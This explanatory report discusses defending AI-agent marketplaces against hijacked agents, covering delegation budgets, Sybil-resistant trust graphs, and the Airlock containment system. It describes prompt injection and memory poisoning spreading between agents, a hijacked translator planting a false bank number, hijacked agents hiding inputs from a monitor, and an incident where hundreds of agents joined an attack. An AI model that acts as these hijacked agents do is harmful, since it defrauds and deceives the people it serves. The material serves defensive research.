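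For example, a client's assistant, A, hires an agent, P, which hires a table translator, T. Muruaga's sample damage values are 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared team document, 0.72 for a customer record, 0.78 for an outside email and 0.88 for a production database. By default, each agent's ceiling is at most 70% of the ceiling of the agent that hired it. A starts with a ceiling of 1 and changes one calendar entry before hiring P.

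| Agent | On its list | Ceiling | Used | Left | Can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All five | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 | Everything except the database |
| P | Calendar, document, customer record | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.56 | Calendar, document |
| T | Calendar, document | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.35 | Calendar |

If someone hijacks T, the customer records and the document are safe. But an uncompromised T can't open the document either, although its task is to translate the document's tables. The operator could keep every ceiling at 1, and the theorem would still hold, since it guarantees only that the blast radius doesn't grow. T could then open the document, but the budget would give no extra protection further down the chain.

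### Several sub-agents at once

The theorem compares each agent with the one before it, so it doesn't limit the combined damage from several sub-agents. Suppose P hires three, each with T's list and its own copy of T's budget. The theorem covers each of them in the sense that none can reach a kind of resource that P couldn't. But with 0.56 left, P could change four calendar entries, while the three sub-agents, with 0.35 left each, can change two apiece, or six in total.

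Separate copies of the budget can violate the theorem even in a single chain. If A changes a customer record after hiring P, A has only 0.14 left, but P's copy still has 0.56, so P can reach the document and A can't. The proof assumes that each agent's used amount is at least as large as the previous agent's, so the gateway has to keep updating the used amount after the delegation.

A single count for the whole session would solve both problems. The three sub-agents would share the remaining 0.35 and could change only two calendar entries in total. Muruaga requires the gateway to update a budget before each action. However, the theorem is about a chain, and the 99 delegation tests used chains of two to eight hops. An operator who plans to run sub-agents in parallel should test that the sub-agents share one count.

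### Who decides how much damage counts

Whoever runs the system assigns the damage values when setting it up. Muruaga's default formula is

damage = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

Scope depends on how many people or systems the damage would affect. A customer record scores 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0 on the three factors, for a combined score of 0.72. The budget ceiling comes from the organisation's own estimate of how much harm the task could do.

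The damage values are judgements, and the theorem holds even if they are badly wrong, provided everyone in the chain uses the same ones. If the operator had given customer records a value of 0.40 instead of 0.72, P could have reached them. A client may disagree with the operator about how serious a leak would be. A marketplace that earns fees from completed jobs has fewer refusals and more income when damage values are low, so clients should be able to see the values before they hand over confidential files.

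### What the tests found

Muruaga tested the system on public collections of hijacking attempts. One test inserted the attacker's chosen action right after the agent's first legitimate step, as if the attacker already controlled the model. In this test, the gateway stopped every attempt to send data or money out. Without it, 75% to 100% of those attempts succeeded, depending on the setting. The gateway also reduced the success rate of destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of manipulation, such as creating false calendar entries, from 90.5% to 12.1%.

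Another collection, InjecAgent, has 544 attempts to steal data and 510 attempts to cause direct harm. The gateway blocked all the thefts but let through 60.4% of the direct attacks, which needed only a single permitted action. P's hijacker also needs only one permitted action to deliver a bad translation, so P's buyers would still need the exposure cap.

The protection against data theft also depended on a complete list of forbidden combinations of actions. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of attempted data thefts succeeded. An attacker can also read a file in one session and send it in another, because the gateway doesn't keep its history between sessions.

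Most of these results come from the rules about combinations and declared tasks and provide little evidence about whether the damage budgets are well chosen. The tests are also synthetic. Muruaga designed the more adaptive attacks himself, and the preprint contains no data from working deployments.

### What limits cost honest agents

The gateway also blocked legitimate work. Muruaga tested agents running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 combinations of an ordinary task and a planted instruction. Without the gateway, the agents completed about 84% of the ordinary tasks. That share fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points, or roughly a tenth of the successful work, when a simulated person could approve such actions. With approvals, the completion rate for travel tasks fell by almost nothing, while the rate for tasks in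 the workplace chat program Slack fell from 73% to 60%.

If P lost a tenth of its jobs, its owner would lose $8 an hour, or about $5,800 in a month of continuous work. Restricting P could be worth that loss if it prevented the theft of one valuable contract a month, but not if only $10 translations were at risk. The client would get the benefit while P's owner paid for it, so a client with sensitive contracts may have to pay more for a restricted translator.

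An exposure cap costs nothing until the agent reaches it, which depends on how quickly buyers confirm the work. The most jobs an agent can do per hour is

cap ÷ (price per job × hours until confirmation)

The table compares P's $500 cap with a newcomer's $25 cap. The newcomer could also do 20 jobs an hour at $10 each, but it can have only two jobs awaiting confirmation at a time.

| Time until buyers confirm a job | Newcomer, $25 cap | P, $500 cap |
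|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 jobs an hour | 20 jobs an hour |
| 1 hour | 2 jobs an hour | 20 jobs an hour |
| 2.5 hours | 0.8 jobs an hour | 20 jobs an hour |
| 24 hours | 2 jobs a day | 50 jobs a day |

With a 24-hour delay, even P loses almost nine tenths of its work. Faster confirmation is better than a higher cap because it allows more honest work without letting a hijacker take more. Buyers could use a second agent to check each translation, but a checker built on the same model might miss the same errors.

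### Should a good record widen an agent's authority?

One argument against ever letting reputation widen permissions is that a long record makes an agent more attractive to hijack, and the hijacker gains the extra authority. Muruaga's design follows a related principle, in which authority can only narrow as agents pass it on. But this applies only within one session, so an operator could still give a reliable agent more authority at the start of the next.

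Tomašev and colleagues would instead let agents with high reputations work with little intervention, because constant checks are expensive. Their view holds up for limits on money. If buyers take an hour to confirm each job, raising P's cap from $25 to $500 lets it do 20 jobs an hour instead of two, which earns its owner an extra $72 an hour. It also lets a hijacker take up to $475 more. P earns that much extra in less than seven hours of honest work, so the higher cap is worthwhile unless hijacks are extremely common. Because buyers bear the risk while the owner gets the income, the marketplace could require the owner to deposit the extra $475.

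Reputation is a much weaker reason to widen access to data. P needs only the contract it is translating, however many jobs it has done. Access to every contract in the archive would hardly speed up its work, and it would let a hijacker steal them all. Tomašev and colleagues also tie permissions in high-stakes work to the immediate task. A marketplace can therefore raise P's cap for a good record, up to a fixed maximum, while giving P access only to the files each job requires.

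An agent should lose authority as soon as its record gets worse. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic circuit breakers that cancel an agent's permissions, and any it has passed on, when its reputation drops suddenly or a monitor detects suspicious behaviour. A competitor could trigger a breaker with false reports, so the breaker should only suspend the agent.

### Forty newcomers

Even a well-enforced cap applies to only one identity. Suppose a marketplace trusts P with $500 and each newcomer with $25. A dishonest owner who registers 40 newcomers can take $1,000, twice as much as he could through P, and he doesn't need to build up a record first. If the marketplace lowered the newcomers' cap to $10, he could still take $1,000 by registering 100 identities. With 182 identities, the size of the largest batch that Xiong and colleagues found on Ethereum, he could take $4,550 at $25 each.

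Sharif gives a similar example, in which 100 agents at the lowest paying level together spend $5,000 a day. The payment draft requires a joint limit on all agents that belong to one developer but doesn't set an amount. Such a limit works only if the marketplace knows who owns each agent, since an owner who registers under 40 names has 40 separate limits.

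## Limits on losses across a network of agents

The forty newcomers got around P's cap because each new identity came with its own cap. If a marketplace can't tell who owns which agents, it needs a limit that covers all of an attacker's identities together, including those he hasn't created yet. The most promising way to set one is to look at which agents trust each other, because an attacker can't make honest agents vouch for his identities, even though those identities can vouch for one another.

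A trust graph links each agent to every agent it trusts. Some systems let reputation spread along these links without limiting how much buyers can lose. Others set a limit by treating each link as a fixed amount of credit.

### Scores that spread along links

EigenTrust, an algorithm from 2003 for file-sharing networks, spreads scores. Each agent counts its good dealings with every other agent, subtracts the bad ones and replaces any negative result with zero. It then divides the results by their total, so that the shares of its trust add up to 1. If *c*(*j*, *k*) is the share of *j*'s trust that goes to *k*, the algorithm repeats this step until the scores settle:

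new score of *k* = Σ score of *j* × *c*(*j*, *k*)

The sum runs over all agents *j*, and trust from an agent with a high score counts for more. The division stops an agent from claiming enormous trust in a friend, but it also discards information about how much good work the trust is based on. If a buyer has dealt only with P, P gets all of that buyer's trust, whether P has done one good job or 500.

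Fake identities can also keep the trust that reaches them by vouching only for one another. In the simplest version of the algorithm, they end up with all the trust in the network. The usual remedy is to return a fixed share of all trust to a few pre-trusted agents at every step. If that share is 15% and honest agents direct 5% of their trust to the fake identities, those identities together end up with 22% of all trust, however many there are.

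A 22% share of all trust doesn't limit how much money buyers can send. Payments don't reduce an agent's trust score, so a hundred buyers can look up the same agent and each send it $1,000.

*TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) applies the same approach to AI agents. Each agent gets a list of numbers instead of a single score, so trust earned in medicine doesn't count fully towards legal work. Links backed by a payment carry three times the weight. In a test with 50 agents, fake identities and other attacks reduced the accuracy of the top five search results by at most four percentage points. Only two of the agents were malicious, and the test measured rankings rather than losses.

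More generally, Traupman cites a proof that any symmetric reputation system is open to Sybil attacks. A system is symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of links and not on which agents are in it. An attacker can copy the whole market using fake identities, and the copy of the best agent must receive the same score as the original. Designers can break the symmetry by pre-trusting some agents or by measuring trust from the position of the buyer who is asking, as credit systems do.

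### Links as credit

Suppose a buyer can pay a seller only through a chain of links between them, each with enough free credit to cover the payment. The payment then ties up that much credit on every link in the chain.

In an example from *AgentValve*, two links connect honest agents to the side of an attacker, B, and each link has a capacity of 10 units. If a unit is a dollar, honest agents can have at most $20 at risk with B's side at any time, because every payment from an honest buyer has to cross one of those two links. B can create 10,000 identities and give them links worth $1,000 to one another, but the limit stays at $20. If the limit were instead a cap of $25 per identity, 40 identities could take $1,000.

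Graph theorists call a set of links that separates two sides a cut, and the rule is

value at risk ≤ total capacity of the links from honest agents to attackers

The limit holds for any division of the agents into two sides, so the system doesn't have to know who the attackers are. But nobody can calculate the limit in advance, because nobody knows where the boundary between the attackers and the other agents lies.

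Limits on losses across a network are older than AI agents. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) applied them to voting with SumUp, a system that, with high probability, limits an attacker's bogus votes to the number of links between the attacker's side and honest users. *Bazaar* (Post, Shah and Mislove, 2011) applied them to online marketplaces, where free accounts had made reputations easy to manipulate. Bazaar reserves credit during a sale and uses it up if the buyer reports fraud.

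Credit must be reserved for each payment to limit a buyer's total losses. *Anduin* (2026), a preprint on agent marketplaces, rates a stranger by the largest amount that could flow to it from the buyer through other agents' past dealings. If a buyer has settled $50 with provider P and $30 with another provider, no stranger can score above 80. But two strangers can each score 80, so a buyer who treated the ratings as spending limits could lose $160. If credit is reserved, the first payment leaves less for the second, which prevents this.

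### How AgentValve handles a payment

AgentValve runs Bazaar's method on a blockchain, with no company in charge. Suppose a law firm's agent, F, wants to pay P $10 for a translation. F has never hired P, but it has a $30 link to agent Q, and Q has a $50 link to P.

F first needs a route. The links are public, so F can search them itself or ask a pathfinder, a program that does the search for others. Here the route is F → Q → P, though a larger payment could be split over several paths. F doesn't have to trust the pathfinder, because a contract on the blockchain checks the route and rejects it if any link lacks free credit. Only this check runs on the blockchain, because searching the whole graph there would cost too much.

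If the route passes, the contract pays P and reserves $10 on both links in a single step. The blockchain processes payments one after another, so two buyers can't use the same credit at the same time.

F then reports how the job went. The table shows the free credit on each link, with reserved credit in brackets.

| | F → Q | Q → P | F → P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the payment | $30 | $50 | none |
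| After the payment | $20 ($10) | $40 ($10) | none |
| F reports a good job | $30 | $50 | $10 |
| F is neutral or says nothing before the deadline | $30 | $50 | none |
| F reports a bad job | $20 | $40 | none |

A good report creates a direct link, so F can hire P next time without Q's help. A bad report permanently removes the reserved credit, which reduces what buyers can send to P later. It doesn't get F's money back, because P has already received it. Q also loses $10 of its link to P, even though Q bought nothing.

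### What the limit leaves out

The $20 limit applies to losses at any one time, so attackers can take more over a longer period. The easiest way is to rely on buyers not noticing the bad work before the deadline. The contract then releases the credit, and B's side can take another $20. A longer deadline gives buyers more time to notice, but it also ties up honest agents' credit for longer.

An attacker can also earn new credit by doing good work. A good $10 job adds $10 to a buyer's link and a bad one removes $10, so P's dishonest owner could cheat on every second job without running out of credit. That would earn him an extra $3,000 per 1,000 jobs. He would earn an extra $1,000 if he cheated on one job in six to keep P's score above 0.8, with a forgetting factor of 0.99. Buyers therefore still need a score when choosing whom to hire. AgentValve could also remove more credit for a bad job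 than it adds for a good one.

The guarantee depends on TrustRoots, a few trusted agents whose links get the network started. A hijacked TrustRoot would be especially dangerous, because a new buyer with no links of its own can make its first payment over a TrustRoot's link. The guarantee also assumes that honest buyers recognise bad work and report it in time.

Finally, the limit covers only payments and not the confidential contracts that P handles.

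### A buyer who attacks the network

A malicious buyer can use the same rules to harm honest agents by routing a payment through them and then complaining, which destroys credit on every link along the way. He first needs a link into the honest part of the network, and AgentValve creates one only after he has paid an honest agent and reported a good job.

Let *H* be the largest number of links allowed in a path. A path that starts with the attacker's link has at most *H* − 1 links left between honest agents, and a complaint uses up his own link too. Therefore

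honest credit destroyed ≤ (*H* − 1) × what the attacker has paid honest agents

Suppose *H* is 6, and an attacker pays an honest agent $10 to get a link. He then sends $10 along six links to another of his own identities and complains. He gets that $10 back, but the four links between honest agents lose $10 each, or $40 in total. If he sends the second payment to an honest agent instead, the links between honest agents lose $50, but he has spent $20. A more careful count in *AgentValve* gives a multiplier of *H* − 2 for any *H* above 2, so the worst case here is $40 lost for every $10 spent.

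The attack may cost him less than this suggests. He received a real service for his first $10, and if the seller refunds the money, he still keeps his link. He can also do harm without complaining, by tying up credit until the deadline and then reserving it again, which the formula doesn't cover.

The damage also depends on which links the attacker destroys. On a graph built from real Ethereum payments, removing the single most central link cut off 11.8% of the pairs of agents that could previously reach each other. Removing about 1% of links, chosen the same way, cut off 36%, compared with 1.8% for links chosen at random. On a denser artificial graph, the targeted removal cut off only 0.5%, so a young market with few links is the easiest to disrupt.

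### What the tests found

The Ethereum graph covers payments between owners of ERC-8004 agents from 29 January to 2 August 2026. It has 1,055 owners and 1,628 links, with a median capacity of about $12. The graph is optimistic because it assumes that every past payment left the customer satisfied.

The researchers attached up to 10,000 fake identities to chosen parts of this graph and of an artificial one. The value at risk stayed within the limit, whereas two rules based on total feedback allowed 10,000 times as much. This result was predictable from the proof and from the comparison rules, which the researchers had set to match AgentValve's limit for a single identity, but it shows that the program follows the design.

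Honest buyers often couldn't pay. The next test used 100 payments of up to about $12 between agents that were already connected, and varied the length and number of paths.

| Longest path | Most paths per payment | Payments that went through | Reverse-attack multiplier (*H* − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 links | 1 | 13% | 1 |
| 6 links | 4 | 41% | 5 |
| 10 links | 8 | 50% | 9 |

Longer paths let more payments through but give a malicious buyer more links to destroy. Because the links were too small, 44% of the payments would have failed at any setting. On an artificial graph of 8,192 agents with six links each, every payment went through at the most generous setting. Real markets may or may not become that dense. Only 1.8% of possible pairs in the Ethereum graph were connected at all.

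A payment over a direct link costs between $0.04 and $0.21 in blockchain fees, about three times as much as a plain transfer. Filing a positive report as well brings the total to between $0.06 and $0.29. These fees are acceptable for a $10 translation but too high for a job worth a few cents. The figures are estimates based on measured computation and assumed prices, because the prototype ran on a local test blockchain.

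### What newcomers pay

A new seller has no links, so nobody can pay it. In AgentValve, it can buy a link from a TrustRoot for a nonrefundable fee equal to the link's capacity. An attacker who creates 40 identities and buys a $25 link for each spends $1,000 to put $1,000 at risk, so creating them gains him nothing.

This is easier on honest newcomers than the $132 entry fee it would have taken to deter P's owner. A seller that earns $4 a job recovers a $10 fee after three jobs. But with a single $10 link, it can serve only one new customer at a time, waiting for each report before taking the next. A TrustRoot also has a limited budget for such links, so some newcomers may have to wait.

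A rival can easily destroy a newcomer's only link by registering a new buyer, paying $10 for a job and complaining. The newcomer keeps the $10, so it has lost no money overall, but it can't take another customer until it gets a new link.

New buyers have an easier start because they can use a TrustRoot's link to a seller for their first payment. Under *Anduin*'s rule, a buyer with no past dealings would give every seller a score of zero, so it would need another way to choose its first seller.

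### When someone hijacks a trusted agent

The limit is much weaker against a hijacker than against fake identities. Hijacking P moves it from the honest side of the boundary to the attacker's side, so every link that leads to P becomes part of the cut.

P has done 500 good jobs at $10 each. If 20 buyers shared these jobs equally and reported every one, each buyer has a $250 link to P, and the links total $5,000. At P's usual pace, the hijacker can take all $5,000 in 25 hours, even if buyers report every failure at once. A score with a forgetting factor of 0.99 would have stopped the hijacker after $220, and an exposure cap would have done so after $500.

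The cut still limits losses through fake identities. The hijacker can use P's name to vouch for any number of them, but buyers who reach them through P all draw on the same $5,000 of credit. A marketplace could therefore combine the methods, using a $500 cap on P to limit what a hijacker can take through an established agent and the links to limit what he can take through many new ones.

The total is large because AgentValve's links don't fade with age. If P's links lost 1% of their capacity with every new job, their total could never exceed $1,000. But honest agents would then have less credit to pass on, and the Ethereum graph already had too little.

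### Withdrawing a link

A buyer that learns of the hijack should also be able to withdraw its trust, but AgentValve has no operation for this. A complaint about a $10 job removes only $10, and the remaining $240 of the buyer's link can still support other agents' payments to P.

*ERC-8107* (Bryan, 2025), a proposed standard still under review, lets agents withdraw their trust in one another. Agents with names on the Ethereum Name Service publish signed statements that they trust another agent marginally or fully. A gatekeeper can then admit any agent it reaches through a chain of these statements, up to five links long by default. Because the links carry no amounts, an attacker with one good link can vouch for 40 new names and get them all admitted, unless the gatekeeper demands shorter chains or requires every chain to pass through an established agent.

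The standard distinguishes withdrawal from denial. Suppose Alice trusts Bob and Carol, and Bob also trusts Carol. If Alice withdraws her trust in Carol, she removes only her direct link to Carol, and Carol can still reach her through Bob. If Alice denies Carol, every chain from Alice that includes Carol fails, even if Bob still trusts Carol. An assistant whom Alice has authorised to manage her name can withdraw trust on her behalf, but only Alice can issue a denial.

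Alice's denial has no effect on other gatekeepers. This protects honest agents from false accusations, because a rival can't shut Carol out of the whole network. But true warnings don't spread either, so other gatekeepers keep accepting a hijacked agent until each one denies it separately. TrustFlow does spread complaints, through negative links. In its test, serious complaints against the two malicious agents cut their reputation by 60% to 66%. But its proof that scores settle requires an agent's complaints to have less than 18% of the weight of its recommendations.

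A withdrawal can be undone because signed statements carry no signing date. Someone who holds an old statement that Alice never published can submit it after she withdraws and restore the link. Bryan therefore recommends that she first deny the agent, then cancel all her unpublished statements, and only then investigate. This also cancels her unpublished statements about everyone else, so she has to sign those again.

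A denial also applies to a name, not to the blockchain address behind it. If Carol has a second name that Bob trusts, and both names lead to the same address, a gatekeeper that checks only addresses will still let her in. Alice has to deny every name she knows of, or keep a separate list of blocked addresses.

A credit network could adopt the simpler part of this by letting buyers withdraw their remaining credit on a link. If each of P's 20 buyers did so after its first bad translation, they would lose a total of $200 instead of $5,000.

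## Containing what a compromised agent has already passed on

Buyers who withdraw their credit from P protect themselves against its next bad translation. But the bad translations P has already delivered stay in the buyers' files, where other agents may be using them, and the ratings P gave other agents still count towards those agents' scores.

### One bad translation and three agents

Suppose a company hires P to translate a supplier's contract, and P's hijacker replaces the supplier's bank account number with his own. At 10:00 the company's contract agent reads the translation and saves the payment details in a memory that all the company's agents share. At 10:30 the payments agent reads that entry and schedules a $300 payment for 17:00. The marketplace discovers the hijack and revokes P at 11:00, but the $300 still goes to the hijacker at 17:00.

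No agent exceeded its permissions. P was allowed to write the translation, the contract agent to update the memory, and the payments agent to pay suppliers up to $1,000. Cancelling all the authority P held or had delegated would not have stopped the payment, because the payments agent got its authority from the company. If the supplier charges $300 a month, the company will pay the hijacker that amount every month until someone corrects the memory, even though the translation counted as a $10 risk toward P's exposure cap.

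Instructions can spread the same way false data does. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on how failures cross between parts of an agent system. In one cited study, a compromised agent passed malicious instructions to others in ordinary messages. Other studies show false claims spreading through debate between agents, and attackers planting text in memory that is later used to steal data. If P's translation had contained such instructions, the contract agent might have been hijacked too, and it had permissions of its own.

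According to Jing and colleagues, how fast a compromise spreads depends on which agents communicate and which share memory. They suggest that dividing up memory may work better in the long run than filtering prompts. For example, the company could let the payments agent take account numbers only from a supplier register that the contract agent can't edit.

### How Airlock finds the affected work

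*AIRLOCK*, a 2026 preprint by Zhan, Forough and colleagues, describes a system that tries to stop the consequences of a bad output without stopping everything else. It cites the July 2026 incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, after OpenAI had halted earlier experiments.

Airlock depends on records made before anything goes wrong. Each computer runs a supervising program through which agents exchange data and take outside actions. The program logs every task, message, file read, file write and outside action. A coordinator combines the logs into a graph that links each output to the tasks that used it. The graph also links successive turns of a conversation, because a false statement in one turn can affect all later ones. If an agent doesn't declare which inputs it used, Airlock treats everything the agent received as used.

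When an alert identifies a bad output, Airlock follows the links forward from it. It marks a task as tainted if the task used an item after that item became tainted. In the example, the trace leads from P's translation to the contract agent's task, the memory entry, the payments agent's task and the payment due at 17:00. Airlock does not mark a payroll agent that never read the entry.

Full quarantine, the default response, pauses every tainted task and holds back its outputs and pending actions. The payment is held, the payments agent stops working on it, and payroll continues.

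A more selective response requires the operator to say which actions need protection. These might include payments but not answers to staff questions. Airlock then looks for the cheapest set of controls that separates tainted work from every protected action:

minimise Σ *c*(*a*) over the chosen controls *a*, leaving no route from tainted work to a protected action

Here *c*(*a*) is an estimate of how much healthy work control *a* would interrupt. In the example, taking away the payments agent's permission to pay might be enough, and the agent could keep answering questions.

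A control is useless if it arrives too late. Airlock therefore counts a control only if

current time + 0.05 seconds + *L* < *d*

where *L* is the time a command is expected to take to reach the right computer (0.4 seconds by default) and *d* is the earliest moment the action could happen. A payment six hours away leaves plenty of time, but a command to a machine may not.

Agents also keep working while Airlock calculates, so for the selective response it puts temporary holds around the tainted work if the first set of controls might not be enough. Airlock waits for every affected computer to confirm its controls, checks the logs for anything that slipped past, and only then lifts the holds it doesn't need. Zhan and colleagues prove that no tainted work can trigger a protected action after that check succeeds. The proof assumes that the supervising programs see every relevant action and that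 the alert named the true source. In the main tests, the check succeeded a median of 0.18 seconds after the alert.

### Compared with stopping one agent or all of them

Stopping the source works well if no other agent has read its output yet. In a simulated smart-home service, an early alert let the operator block a bad schedule before the assistant read it, and all 45 of the assistant's answers were correct. When the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant had started work, blocking the schedule prevented none of the 13 wrong lamp commands that followed.

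Cancelling queued actions also helps little. Across the tests, agents had issued only one of the 76 preventable harmful actions when the alert came. The other 75 would have come from work they hadn't started.

Zhan and colleagues compared Airlock with the controls in A2A, the protocol for communication between agents, and LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. The table shows the share of runs with no harmful action after the alert, and how much of the healthy work at risk survived without being redone.

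| Response | Runs with no harmful action after the alert | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the faulty agent (A2A) | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| Block its output (A2A) | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| Cancel everything (A2A) | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| Cancel the whole run (LangGraph) | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint (LangGraph) | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Full quarantine (Airlock) | 42 of 42 | 83% |
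| Selective response (Airlock) | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Returning to a checkpoint eventually completed the work that the compromise had not affected, but it also repeated 25 actions that affected things outside the system. Switching on a lamp twice may be harmless, but sending a payment twice costs money.

The gap between Airlock's two responses is less certain than it looks from the medians. In 36 matched pairs of runs, the selective response kept only 2.9 percentage points more work than full quarantine, a difference that could be due to chance. The selective response was clearly better in ten runs where tainted tasks kept starting new tasks and taking undeclared actions. It kept all the healthy work in those runs, while full quarantine kept 54%.

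These comparisons used scripted workers and alerts that named the true source. Another experiment used language models, which prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar. In every run where the calendar contained one false booking, the model that read it treated it as real. Without containment, the agents then sent wrong lamp commands and posted wrong announcements. With either of Airlock's responses, they sent no wrong commands and posted no wrong announcements after the alert, on any of the six model set-ups.

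When the false booking affected all the rooms, full quarantine stopped the assistant from answering any of six questions about the day's schedule, while the selective response let it answer five correctly. But in the smart-home service with the late alert, the selective response let through about 33 tainted answers per run, because the operator hadn't marked answers as needing protection. This matters for P, whose harmful output is text. Its buyers would have to protect documents as well as payments, so the selective response could keep less of their work going.

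Recording everything slowed each handoff to between 165 and 836 milliseconds, compared with 7 to 50 under A2A. Total workflow time differed from A2A by only up to 8.5% in either direction, because agents spend most of their time on the work itself.

### What escapes the trace

Airlock can't follow a link that nobody recorded. If an accountant copies the false account number from the shared memory into a private spreadsheet, and another agent uses that spreadsheet to make a payment, the graph shows no connection with P. The same happens if the contract agent emails the number through an account that the supervising program doesn't control.

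Agents that deliberately evade the system are also outside its scope. An agent may declare which inputs it used, so a hijacked agent could presumably leave out the bad one. Airlock's default is to treat every input as used, which is safer but marks too much as tainted. In a trial with three coding agents revising a document, one agent received an outdated version three times, and Airlock marked 11 of the 22 entries on their shared board as tainted. An agent that read a tainted file to repair it also became tainted.

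The alert may also point to a symptom instead of the cause. If the company notices the wrong payment but doesn't know where the account number came from, Airlock can search backwards for likely sources. In 36 test runs where containment started from the symptom, Airlock prevented further harm in 27. The other nine all came from a workflow in which the bad output had also fed separate branches.

The number of agents was also a problem. With 63 agents, the coordinator fell behind in reading the logs, often by half a minute or more, and harmful actions occurred after the alert in 21 of 22 runs. Airlock correctly reported that it couldn't confirm containment, but this didn't stop the actions. A marketplace with thousands of agents would need a different way of processing the records.

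Even successful containment leaves the false account number in the company's memory. Airlock blocks outside actions but doesn't repair agents' memories. Jing and colleagues observe that shared memory makes it much harder to return to an earlier state. Someone has to correct the entry and every summary based on it before lifting the holds.

### Which of P's ratings to strike out

P may also have rated other agents. Suppose its hijacker posts 22 false reports of failure about a rival, R, whose record is as good as P's was. Those reports are enough to push R's score below 0.8, and revoking P doesn't restore it.

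To correct the score, the marketplace needs the individual reports, each with its date and author. If it kept only the two running totals, it can't tell which of R's recorded failures P reported. With the reports, it can delete the 22 false ones and recalculate, which restores the score to 0.990. On ERC-8004, where a marketplace can't withdraw P's reports, it would have to leave them out of its own calculation.

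Deleting every rating the compromised agent P ever gave is the simplest rule, but it also punishes agents that earned their ratings. If P gave good ratings to a table translator, T, for 40 jobs and nobody else has rated T, deleting them lowers T's score from 0.97 to 0.5. In a market where a few reviewers write most of the feedback, this rule could leave many honest agents without a record.

The starting date should therefore depend on what went wrong:

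| Cause | Strike out ratings from |
|---|---|
| Planted instructions | The moment P first read them |
| Stolen key | The last rating the owner can confirm as his own |
| New model or prompt | The change, if the new version proves unreliable |
| Dishonest owner | The beginning, except for ratings with independent support |

The rule should cover praise as well as complaints, since a hijacker may have used P to promote his other agents. It should also cover ratings from before the revocation, because the worst ones probably came then.

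Often nobody knows exactly when a hijack began. P's first bad job shows only the latest time it could have begun, because the hijacker may have done honest work at first. The marketplace could give ratings from the uncertain period no weight until someone has reviewed them. If P's key was stolen, the marketplace needs timestamps from someone other than P, because the thief can sign a report with any date.

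Correcting R's score doesn't bring back the customers R lost while the score was wrong. If R earns its owner as much as P did, every hour R spends below the line costs him up to $80. The marketplace should at least tell the buyers who turned R away that the score was wrong.

P's output may also have caused bad ratings for agents that used it. The company might blame its payments agent for sending $300 to the wrong account, although the records show that the account number came from P. Moving the whole failure to P's record would be fair if the payments agent had no way to notice the error. But if it paid a new account without checking with the supplier, it made a mistake of its own. Excusing every agent that relied on bad input would remove agents' reason to check their input.

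### Should those who vouched for P lose standing?

Some agents may have recommended P or passed work to it. AgentValve already makes these agents share some of the loss, because a complaint about P also uses up credit on the links that led buyers to P.

The case for shared liability is that someone with nothing to lose has little reason to check. Suppose agent Q earns $3 for each agent it vouches for. One in ten applicants is dishonest, and a check that costs $2 reduces this to one in fifty. If Q loses *L* whenever an agent it vouched for cheats, the check pays for itself when

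(0.10 − 0.02) × *L* > $2

so *L* has to be more than $25. With no liability, Q earns more by skipping the check and vouching for everyone.

Too much liability stops Q from vouching at all. After paying for the check, Q has $1 left, and its expected loss is 2% of *L*. If *L* is above $50, Q loses money even when it is careful. With these invented figures, a penalty between $25 and $50 makes Q careful, while a higher one shuts out newcomers who need someone to vouch for them.

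Hijacks upset this balance, because a check done when P was honest can't reveal a hijack that happens months later. If *L* is $30, a careful Q expects to earn $0.40 for each agent it vouches for. A further 5% chance of an unforeseeable hijack would cost it $1.50 on average, so Q would stop vouching even though it had done nothing wrong. A fairer rule would hold Q responsible only for problems that a reasonable check would have found, but then someone has to decide what was reasonable.

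Liability can also spread too far. If 20 agents vouched for P and 20 others vouched for each of them, a penalty that travels two steps can reach 420 agents, most of which will never have dealt with P. An attacker could exploit this by getting a respected agent to vouch for him and then misbehaving on purpose. Stopping the penalty after one step and limiting it to an amount each vouching agent agreed to in advance would prevent the widest damage.

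Shared liability can also discourage disclosure. Suppose Q's owner is the first to notice that P has gone wrong, but would have to pay the penalty if he reported it. He could quietly withdraw his recommendation while P's buyers went on losing $200 an hour. The marketplace can reduce this temptation by waiving the penalty for anyone who reports a problem promptly. It shouldn't let the reporter keep any money he made from the fraud, or an accomplice could vouch for a thief, take a share and then report him.

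Delegation is different because the buyer never chose P. Suppose an agency agent accepts translation jobs and passes some to P. The agency took the buyer's money and could have checked the work, so a bad translation should count against it like any other failed job. If the agency sends all its work to P, 22 failures bring its score below 0.8 as well, but if it sends P only one job in ten, the same 22 failures leave its score at about 0.90. The ordinary score therefore already rewards agencies that don't depend on one provider, and an extra penalty for trusting P would punish an agency twice for the same failures.

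### What NIST asks of operators

Official US guidance also includes prompt disclosure. On 16 October 2026, the US standards institute NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.) The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

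National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* recommends that operators keep timestamped, tamper-evident logs complete enough to reconstruct what an agent did. After an incident, they should shut down the affected agents, pause similar ones and check whether those were involved. They should also revoke any credentials the affected agents reached and rebuild damaged systems from verified versions. Before restarting, they should check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

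Operators should also notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including those who weren't its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their incident responders. In P's case, the company could use a timeline to identify which translations to distrust. The operator would have to remove any other customers' contracts from the transcripts before sharing them.

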